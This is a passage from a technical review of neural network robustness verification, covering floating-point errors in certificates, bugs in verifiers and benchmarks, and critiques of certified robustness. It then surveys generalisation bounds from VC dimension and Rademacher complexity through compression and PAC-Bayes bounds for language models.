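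Murray found false certificates for networks running in single precision, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the standard radii for these models, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no counterexample in single precision. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are much smaller than the slack in most certificates.

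After Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors large, the MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. The certifier could not detect the change because the altered network was almost the same as the original in exact arithmetic.

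A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this, since rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant for the exact network and adds a separate bound on the rounding. In simplified form, let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin, and suppose that rounding changes the margin by at most d at every input within ε of x. The computed margin at x may be d too high, the exact margin may fall by Lε on the way to x′, and rounding at x′ may take away another d. The answer therefore stays the same if

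computed margin at x > L · ε + 2d

The bound on d comes from standard error analysis. For a sum of n terms, added in any order, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) · u times the sum of their absolute values. Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision, so the bound for the three-term sum is 2 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 4. This crude bound covers both 0 and 1. It grows with the size of the terms, so a network with huge intermediate values fails the check.

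Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejects every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample. It lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 model. The method covers fully connected networks with ReLU units and assumes a standard form of rounding. Murray checked the theory in a proof assistant (software that verifies mathematical proofs), but the Python program that issues the certificates is separate and unverified.

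Randomized smoothing avoids part of the problem because it samples the predictions of the deployed program itself. But its proof assumes exactly Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

### Verifying the network's code

Another approach is to translate the network into a programming language and verify the resulting code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) does this in C, where the code specifies the order of operations. One of its examples is SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign always increases with x, but in single precision an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A proof in exact arithmetic that SoftSign never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

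Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 tasks with known answers. The property being checked was true in about half of them. With 15 minutes per task, the tools were right on 11% of tasks on average, wrong on 3%, and undecided on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Of the 225 wrong answers in total, 215 were false alarms. The other ten were false proofs, which are more dangerous, and all came from PeSCo.

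Most of the correct answers were about single functions or layers. On 331 tasks with small networks from the neural network verification competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. These networks have 64 to 512 units, while verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can often handle millions of weights. Since then, the 2025 version of ESBMC has solved 231 of the 912 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version has solved 114 with no errors.

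### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are programs too, and a bug in one can produce false proofs for years. Around 2022 and 2023, ESBMC declared many unsafe programs safe because one of its algorithms was implemented incorrectly. Its developers discovered the error only when Manino and colleagues released the first version of their benchmark. The number of wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero.

Such mistakes are hard to find with ordinary benchmarks because, when no tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether a claimed proof is correct. SAT ReLU, the benchmark that turns logical formulas into networks, avoids this problem by using formulas with known answers. To build an unsatisfiable formula in the version for C code, Manino and colleagues start with the contradiction "p and not p". They then repeatedly replace a clause c with two clauses, "c or q" and "c or not q", which together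 are equivalent to c. Each replacement makes the formula longer but keeps it unsatisfiable.

The answers are reliable only if the translation into a network is also correct. Manino and colleagues found a mistake in this step of the 2017 hardness proof by Katz and others. The condition meant to force every input close to 0 or 1 also holds for all values in between. Manino and colleagues' correction is the condition given earlier, which uses ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), and the proof works with it.

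According to Ladner and colleagues, some of the 60 instances in SoundnessBench contain counterexamples deliberately made hard for gradient-based attacks to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of those instances has a bug.

The 2026 competition included both benchmarks but did not use the known answers for scoring. A tool lost points for a false proof only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, so some false proofs may have earned points. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers in future.

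The organisers did change the rule for valid counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs and outputs that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. An input just outside the region could therefore refute a property that was true inside it, and two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running networks. If the outputs violated the property exactly, tools that had claimed a proof lost points. If the outputs violated it only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the input still received full points, but the other tools lost none.

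Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic. A correct proof about the exact network could still count as wrong if rounding in that run pushed an output over the limit.

Their count of incorrect results or missing counterexamples is 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools had none. The totals also include reported violations that lack a valid counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT's count of 94 compares with 2,637 instances that it settled.

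Some tools check their own results. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value falls within the bounds ACT computed. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but finding none doesn't show that the bounds are correct.

A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Anyone can already check a counterexample by running the network on it. For a true property, the proof can list the cases into which the verifier split the region, with the inequalities that rule out a counterexample in each. In the two-unit example with y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, one case had both units on, so that y = 2.5 − 2x₁. For that case the proof needs only the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 and the multiplier 2, from which a checker can derive y ≥ 0.5. Because every case requires an entry, the proof of a hard property may be very long.

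Ladner and colleagues cite research from 2022 onwards on such proofs, including a paper by NeuralSAT's developers. In the longer term, they aim to make these proofs compulsory in the competition. A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it applies only to the network in exact arithmetic unless it also accounts for the program's rounding.

### Certified robustness and security

Even a correct certificate for the deployed program may protect less than its name suggests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that it may amount to "security theater" if users misunderstand it.

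Cullen and colleagues start from the fact that a certificate doesn't show that the model's answer is right. Certified accuracy accounts for this in tests, but a user at run time doesn't know the correct label. An input that an attacker has already altered, and that the model now misclassifies, can also have a valid certificate. They conclude that a certificate doesn't reveal whether an input has been attacked, and that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information.

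The second part of that conclusion goes too far. Suppose the user receives an input x′ with a certified radius of 0.5, and the attacker moved the original x by at most 0.5. Then x lies within the certified region around x′, so the model gives both the same answer. The user can't tell whether an attack took place but knows that it did not change the answer. If the attacker moved x by 0.8, however, x′ may be well inside the region of a wrong class and still have a valid certificate. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works against an attacker with a known limit, but the user doesn't know that limit and can't learn it from a certificate.

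They also point out that attackers need not stay within the perturbation set. Shifting or rotating an image can change it a great deal by the usual distance measures without changing what it shows. For example, if a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide moves one pixel sideways on a black background, 40 pixels switch between black and white. The L2 distance is then √40, or about 6.3, far beyond a certified radius of 1. Other attacks, such as planting hidden behaviour in a model during training or stealing the model, don't alter the input at all.

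An L2 certificate still gives some protection when an attacker uses a different measure of distance. It covers a smaller change to every input value, as in the earlier comparison of LipNeXt with MTL-IBP, and any change whose absolute values add up to no more than its radius. Cullen and colleagues say that such an attacker can negate a certificate, but their own theorem supports only a weaker claim.

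One answer to this criticism is to certify a more realistic perturbation set. A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a generative model that produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, so the verifier has to cover a range of the generator's settings instead of a range of pixel values. The proof is then relevant only to the extent that the generator's images are realistic. Cullen and colleagues themselves mention certificates for text-like sequences that cover insertions and deletions.

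They also worry that attackers can use the certified radii to narrow the search for adversarial examples, and they recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model. This risk is a good reason to keep the radii private, but it doesn't make any certificate false. An attacker who has the weights could often compute the radii anyway.

Cullen and colleagues also expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions. They accept that certificates can improve security, but don't think this settles the objection that partial protection is better than none. The objection has some force, because attackers have repeatedly defeated ordinary defences with new methods, whereas a certificate rules out every attack within its region in advance. They answer a second objection, that certification is still a tool for specialists, by saying that non-technical decision-makers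 may overestimate it too. Both answers are plausible, but they cite no study of people who use certified models.

They mainly compare certification with differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics with a mathematical limit on what they reveal about any individual. Attention to practical use led researchers in that field to study rounding errors and floating-point attacks that the theory had not covered. Cullen and colleagues recommend that certification researchers follow the example of OpenDP, an open software project for differential privacy whose development includes rigorous checks of code and proofs.

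## Generalisation bounds from the capacity of the model

The held-out test bound is valid only for images that played no part in choosing the network. If it is applied to the training images, it can be far too low. For example, a lookup table that stores 60,000 digits with their labels and answers 0 for every other image has zero training error. Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01 would put its true error at no more than 0.6%, but the true error is about 90%.

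Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, identifies the step where the proof fails. Hoeffding's inequality requires the losses on the images to be independent, but training picks a network because its losses on these particular images are low, so its losses are no longer independent.

### Counting the candidates

We can avoid this problem by proving a bound that holds simultaneously for every network that training might produce, including the one it does produce. For M candidates fixed before anyone sees the data, we can use the earlier correction for reusing a test set, with S now the training sample. The correction adds up the candidates' failure probabilities, a step called the union bound, and gives each candidate a margin of √(ln(M/δ) / 2n).

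*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also mentions a sharper bound for candidates that make no training errors. A candidate with true error above t gets all n images right with probability at most e^(−tn), so the same union bound gives L(h) ≤ ln(M/δ)/n. With a million candidates, 60,000 images and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.03%, compared with 1.2% from the general formula.

A computer stores each of a network's weights in a finite number of bits, so the number of candidates is finite. With p weights of 32 bits each, M is at most 2^(32p). For the small digit network with 79,510 weights, ln M is 1.76 million and the margin is 3.8, or 380 percentage points. Even if each weight could take only two values, the margin would be 68 percentage points.

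In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a more realistic network, a small version of the Inception image classifier. It had 1,649,402 weights and learned from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Counting the possible settings of its 32-bit weights gives a margin of about 1,900 percentage points, whereas its actual generalisation gap was 14 percentage points without data augmentation or other measures against overfitting.

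### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting weight settings counts more than necessary, because many of them give the same answers on the data. With two classes, n images have at most 2ⁿ different labellings, and a class of functions may produce far fewer. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size d of the largest set of points that the class can label in all 2ᵈ ways. If three points in the plane are not in a row, straight lines can split them in all eight ways. No four points can be split in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is 3.

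Once n exceeds d, the class can produce at most (en/d)^d labellings of n points, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. The proof of the VC bound compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Only the labellings of those 2n points matter, so a union bound works even for infinitely many functions. In a standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

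L(h) ≤ L̂(h, S) + √(8 · (d · ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n)

For straight lines and 60,000 examples, the margin is 7 percentage points at δ = 0.01. Neural networks have a much larger VC dimension, which makes the margin too wide to be useful. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with p weights and k layers lies between c · pk · ln(p/k) and C · pk · ln p, for some constants c and C. A margin of 100 percentage points or more guarantees nothing, and the formula above gives a smaller one only if n is at least 44 times d. Even if d were no larger than the number of weights, the small Inception network would need over 70 million images.

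Rademacher complexity takes account of the actual images. For functions h with outputs +1 and −1, assign each training image a label σᵢ by tossing a coin, and let

R = the average over all coin tosses of max over h of (1/n) · (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))

The maximum equals 1 minus twice the error of the best candidate on the coin-toss labels. A single fixed function has R = 0, because it gets half of the labels right on average. A class that can fit any labels has R = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

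L(h) ≤ L̂(h, S) + R + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The bound is therefore vacuous for any class that can fit coin tosses on the training images.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard networks can do this. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one and trained the networks with the same settings as before. These are the CIFAR-10 results without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights):

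| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 inner layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 inner layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training took longer on random labels than on the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. With weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training), it reached 91.18%. Standard measures against overfitting therefore do not generally prevent memorisation, although AlexNet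 with weight decay failed to fit the random labels.

Such capacity doesn't require a large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n given points with d coordinates. The network projects the points onto a line where no two coincide, and its units switch on one after another along that line. The first output weight sets the value at the first point, and each later weight corrects the value at the next point without changing the earlier ones. For 50,000 images of the size they used, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

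The experiment shows that a bound cannot explain the smaller gap with true labels if its margin depends only on the architecture, the number of training examples, the images and the training settings. All of these are the same for true and random labels, so the margin is too. The small Inception network had a gap of 90 points with random labels, so a valid bound of this kind must also allow a gap of at least 90 points with the true labels, where the real gap was 14. This rules out explanations based on VC dimension, on Rademacher complexity for the whole class of networks, or on uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the result, whatever the labels are.

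But the argument does not apply to a bound that depends on the labels or the trained weights. The experiment also does not imply that a network trained on true labels merely memorises them.

### Norms and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this second kind. It measures the learned weights by how far they can stretch their inputs, and compares that with the margins between the correct logit and its strongest rival. For layer i, let sᵢ be the largest factor by which its weights stretch any vector. For each unit in the layer, take the Euclidean length of its list of incoming weights, and let bᵢ be the sum of these lengths. In its simplest form, for a ReLU network with k layers, the complexity is

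R = s₁ · s₂ · … · s_k · ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_k/s_k)^(2/3))^(3/2)

and with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

L ≤ (share of training examples with margin γ or less) + Õ(B · R · ln w / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n))

Here B is the typical length of an input (its root mean square), w is the width of the widest layer, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

Margins allow a coarser count of functions. If two networks' logits differ by much less than γ on every training image, one can replace the other, so a finite collection can represent infinitely many networks. Approximating a layer introduces a small error, which the later layers can enlarge by at most the product of their stretch factors.

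The bound doesn't depend on the number of classes, and it depends on the number of layers and units only through logarithms and the weights themselves. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any answer, but it also doubles R, so the ratio R/γ stays the same. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but the margins divided by R were clearly smaller for random labels. The bound can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones, which VC dimension can't do.

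The bound remains far too large to certify anything. For five layers of 1,000 units with s = 2 and b = 1,000, roughly what independent random weights of similar size would give, R is about 179,000. With B = γ = 10 and 60,000 images, the main term is about 730, or 73,000 percentage points, before including the omitted factors. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if all we know is that the product of the stretch factors is at most r, the Rademacher complexity must grow at least in proportion to r.

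### The case against uniform convergence

All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the generalisation gap for every function in a class at once. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) argues that this approach may itself be the reason such bounds fail to explain why deep networks generalise.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* begins with an experiment on networks with five layers of width 1,024, trained on varying numbers of MNIST digits. The weights were updated after every image, and training stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the error to less than a third but makes the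 bound more than six times as large. The bounds grew mainly because training on more data produced larger weights. They behaved better when each update used a larger batch of images, so the growth is not universal. The paper also reports no strong evidence that margins were inflated only around the training images.

To rule out uniform convergence in general, Nagarajan and Kolter consider the smallest class of functions that such a bound could cover. This class contains only the functions that training produces, after an unlucky fraction δ of the training sets is discarded. They construct a problem in which even this class gives a vacuous bound.

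Each input in the construction has two parts. The first is a signal, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise with D coordinates, each of variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on each of the n training examples. Its signal weights become 2nu, and its noise weights become the sum of each example's noise times its label.

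Suppose D = 1,024n. We can then compute y times the classifier's output, which is positive when the answer is right:

- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1. The error is about 0.003%.
- On a training input, the example's noise also meets its own copy in the weights, which adds about 32. The total is about 36.
- If we flip the sign of that input's noise but keep its signal and label, the copy subtracts 32 instead. The total is about −28, so the answer is wrong.

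Let S′ be the training set S with every noise vector flipped in this way. The classifier trained on S misclassifies all of S′. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is just as likely a training set as S. We may discard training sets with a total probability of at most a quarter, so there is at least a 50% chance that both S and S′ remain. A uniform convergence bound must therefore hold for the classifier trained on S when it is evaluated on S′. Its error on S′ is 100% and its true error is almost zero, so the bound is close to 100 percentage points, even though every classifier in the class has almost no true error.

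Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 60,000, although its error on new points kept falling as the training set grew. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities near the training data.

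On S′, however, the sample error is too high relative to the true error, whereas a guarantee only has to rule out a sample error that is too low. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to a purely one-sided bound, but say that existing techniques bound the gap between the two errors in both directions. In their example, a one-sided bound would hold trivially because every classifier in the class has a true error near zero, but proving the bound would require already knowing this. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit penalties such as weight decay.

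Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that one can apply uniform convergence to a similar but simpler predictor Q and handle the difference separately. On average over training sets,

L(h) − L̂(h) = [L(h) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + [L̂(Q) − L̂(h)]

and only the middle term needs uniform convergence. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a simple Q with no errors at all. One still needs another argument to show that h does almost as well as Q on new data. Negrea and colleagues use a different Q for a similar problem, and another for linear regression with more features than examples. They concede that in both cases uniform convergence fails if applied directly to h.

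This supports uniform convergence as part of an explanation, but does not necessarily provide a bound that anyone can compute. For regression, Q is the model fitted to the same data with the random errors removed from the labels, and nobody knows those errors in real data.

### Which measures track the gap

A bound can be numerically useless and still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), using more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser), trained each network to the same loss, and compared its generalisation gap with about 40 measures of complexity.

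Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that it ranks in the same order as the generalisation gap minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. This score can mislead. A measure based only on the depth of each network would score 0.362 because deeper and shallower networks tend to have different gaps. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in just one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure then scored 0.11.

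Measures based on the product of stretch factors had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so the networks with the larger bounds tended to generalise better. The product is therefore a poor guide for choosing among networks trained on the same data. This doesn't contradict the AlexNet results, which compared different labels and stages of training for one architecture. Zhang and colleagues had seen a smaller sign of the same problem in linear models, where preprocessing MNIST cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. The best measures in the large study were based on sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly.

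*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects to the averaging in the study by Jiang and colleagues, because a measure can do well on average and still fail whenever one particular setting changes. Such a failure is serious if the measure is offered as a general explanation. The paper proposes judging a theory by its worst performance across a family of environments. By that standard, a good average in the earlier study is only weak support for a measure. A later paper, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), states a stronger negative conclusion in its title.

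### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

There is now little disagreement about the values these bounds give. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, weight norms and stretch factors as vacuous at practical scale. Some researchers continue to refine them. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives Rademacher bounds that account for the initial weights, for networks with one hidden layer. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) covers bounds over sets of weights that depend on the data. The survey credits Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, but their theorem concerns only particular constructed problems.

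Wilson argues that there was never a deep mystery, because a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise if it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. He calls this a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each order. It can fit pure noise perfectly, but it fits simple data with a simple curve. A Gaussian process, a statistical model much older than deep learning, also fits CIFAR-10 perfectly when some of the labels are altered, and still generalises reasonably well.

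The same union bound can express this preference. Instead of allowing each candidate a failure probability of δ/M, allow it P(h) · δ, where the shares P(h) are fixed before seeing the data and add up to at most 1. The total is still at most δ, and every candidate satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h, S) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, a network with a share of 2^(−1000) has a margin of 8 points, however many other candidates there are. The bound also distinguishes true from random labels. At most 1/q candidates have a share of q or more, and each fits all 50,000 random labels in ten classes with probability 10^(−50,000). A network that fits them all therefore almost certainly has a share so small that its margin exceeds 100 points.

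This answers Zhang and colleagues' complaint that nobody had found a precise measure by which these enormous models are simple, but it doesn't explain why training finds simple networks. Wilson suggests that simple networks occupy most of the space of weights that fit the data, and cites experiments in which networks generalised competitively when their weights were drawn at random until the loss was low. He agrees that it is an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

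The construction of Nagarajan and Kolter also applies to the weighted bound, because the bound's proof works in both directions and their argument covers bounds that give each function its own margin. For their linear classifier, no choice of shares gives a useful bound on most training sets, because the noise weights differ from one training set to the next and are too complicated to have a large share. Deleting those weights gives a different classifier, which has a good bound. Whether an ordinary trained network has the same problem depends on the length of its shortest description, and any known description gives an upper limit on that length.

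## Generalisation bounds from compression and PAC-Bayes

In the weighted union bound, a network h with a larger share P(h) of the allowed failure probability gets a smaller margin. Compression bounds give the largest shares to the networks with the shortest descriptions.

### The price of a bit

Fix a decoder, meaning a program that turns a string of bits into a network, and give a network with a description of C bits the share

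P(h) = 2^(−C) / C²

Each extra bit roughly halves the share. There are 2^C strings of C bits, so together they get 1/C². Adding this up over all lengths from two bits upwards gives about 0.64, which is within the limit of 1. Without the division by C², the strings of any single length would use up the whole limit. (The division is unnecessary if no description is the beginning of another, because the Kraft inequality then keeps the sum of all the 2^(−C) at or below 1.) Since ln(1/P(h)) = C ln 2 + 2 ln C, the weighted union bound becomes

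L(h) ≤ L̂(h, S) + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every network at once. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), because they reserve half of δ for a second source of error. With ln(2/δ) in the formula, n = 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the penalties are:

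| Length of the description | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 bits | 18.9 points |
| 28,800 bits (3.6 kilobytes) | 100 points |
| A billion weights of 16 bits each | about 74,500 points |

The penalty stays below 100 percentage points only if the description uses less than about 2.9 bits per training example, and below 10 points only if it uses less than about 0.03 bits.

A network with no training errors has a tighter bound. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves that the network's error is at most (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, provided the code satisfies the Kraft inequality. For a 1,000-bit code and 10,000 training examples, the bound is about 7%.

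The bound depends on the training error and the length of the description, but not on the method used to find the network. The decoder does not count towards that length, so it can contain anything fixed before the data arrived, including the architecture, random starting weights or an entire pretrained model.

### Spreading the bet over many networks

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks. We fix the prior P before seeing the data and choose the posterior Q afterwards, in any way we like. To make a prediction, we draw a network at random from Q. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that P and Q need not be related by Bayes' rule, despite their names.

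The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give McAllester's bound in the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

average of L(h) ≤ average of L̂(h, S) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. If Q always picks the same network, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and we are back to paying for the length of a description.

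A wider posterior gives a smaller penalty. Suppose that P gives equal weight to 2^1000 networks. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, choosing a single network gives a penalty of 19 percentage points. If 2^900 of the networks fit the data equally well and Q spreads its weight evenly over them, the KL divergence is 100 ln 2 and the penalty falls to 6 percentage points.

The proof needs one new step. Fix a number λ > 0 and let g(h) = λ(L(h) − L̂(h, S)).

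1. For every Q, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under P. To see this, rewrite the average of e^g under P as an average of e^(g − ln(Q/P)) under Q, which can only leave out positive terms. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.
2. For any single network, the average of e^g over random training sets is at most e^(λ²/8n), by the same lemma of Hoeffding's as in the held-out test bound. Since P does not depend on the training set, the limit still holds after averaging over networks drawn from P.
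3. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^g under P is therefore at most e^(λ²/8n)/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Putting these together and dividing by λ gives

average of (L(h) − L̂(h, S)) ≤ λ/8n + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ

This is one of Catoni's bounds. The first step holds for every Q, so we can choose Q after seeing the data. The second step fails if P depends on the data. The best λ would give a penalty of √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), but that λ depends on a KL divergence that we know only after training. McAllester's bound doesn't require choosing λ, but its penalty includes the extra ln(2√n). *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a newer Catoni-type bound that remains valid when we choose λ after training. This bound gives the same value as the Seeger-Langford bound, a version based on relative entropy that is tighter at low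 error rates.

For neural networks, a common posterior adds independent Gaussian noise to every trained weight. If the prior has the same noise level σ, a weight at distance d from the prior's centre adds d²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence, so moving a weight by one standard deviation adds half a nat, or about 0.7 bits. More noise lowers the KL divergence, but the noisy networks must still classify the training data well. The bound is therefore tighter for trained networks whose loss hardly rises when their weights change. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, this property tracked the generalisation gap best.

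### From handwritten digits to language models

Langford and Caruana (2001) computed useful PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy networks with two hidden units. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) extended the approach to networks with millions of weights, trained on only tens of thousands of MNIST digits. Dziugaite and Roy chose the posterior by minimising the bound, which is valid because the bound holds for all posteriors at once.

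Zhou and others used compression to reach the scale of ImageNet in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018). Four years later, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reported much smaller files and better bounds:

| Dataset | Year | Compressed network | Upper bound on the error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2018 | 6.23 KB | 46% | 90% |
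| MNIST | 2022 | 0.38 KB | 11.55% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 2018 | 358 KB | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 2022 | 46.3 KB | 94.1% | 99.9% |

The 2022 method trains a network within a small subspace of its weights, so that a short list of numbers determines all the weights, and then rounds those numbers to a few levels. For 0.38 KB and 60,000 digits, the square-root formula would add 13 points to the training error, so the 11.55% figure must come from one of the bounds that are tighter at low error rates. On ImageNet, the formula adds about 32 points for 46.3 KB, so most of the 94.1% must come from the compressed network's errors on its own training images. The ImageNet bound is not vacuous, but it is too loose to help anyone decide whether to use the network.

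Language models present two further problems. The first is that their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, has no upper limit, and Hoeffding's inequality requires one. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solves this by prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every token has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α) bits. For GPT-2 and α = 0.5, this limit is 16.6 bits, compared with a loss of 15.6 bits for uniform guessing.

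The other problem is size, which Lotfi and colleagues address with SubLoRA. It starts from LoRA, a common method that restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. A fixed random projection then generates the entries of these thin matrices from a much shorter list of trainable numbers. With SubLoRA they obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including some with nearly a billion weights. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds, the opposite of what one would expect from counting weights.

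### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues applied compression bounds to language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Their decoder contains Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, so the description of a fine-tuned model has to specify only what fine-tuning changed.

Language models normally pick each token at random, so the reward for a prompt is random too. Zhu and colleagues use a standard identity to separate this randomness from the model. Dividing each logit by the sampling temperature, adding independent Gumbel noise to each, and picking the token with the largest result is equivalent to sampling from the softmax. Once the prompt and the noise are fixed, the model determines the answer, so the union bound can treat the noise as part of the data.

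The method has three stages:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a teacher, using a fairly large LoRA adapter (the set of added matrices).
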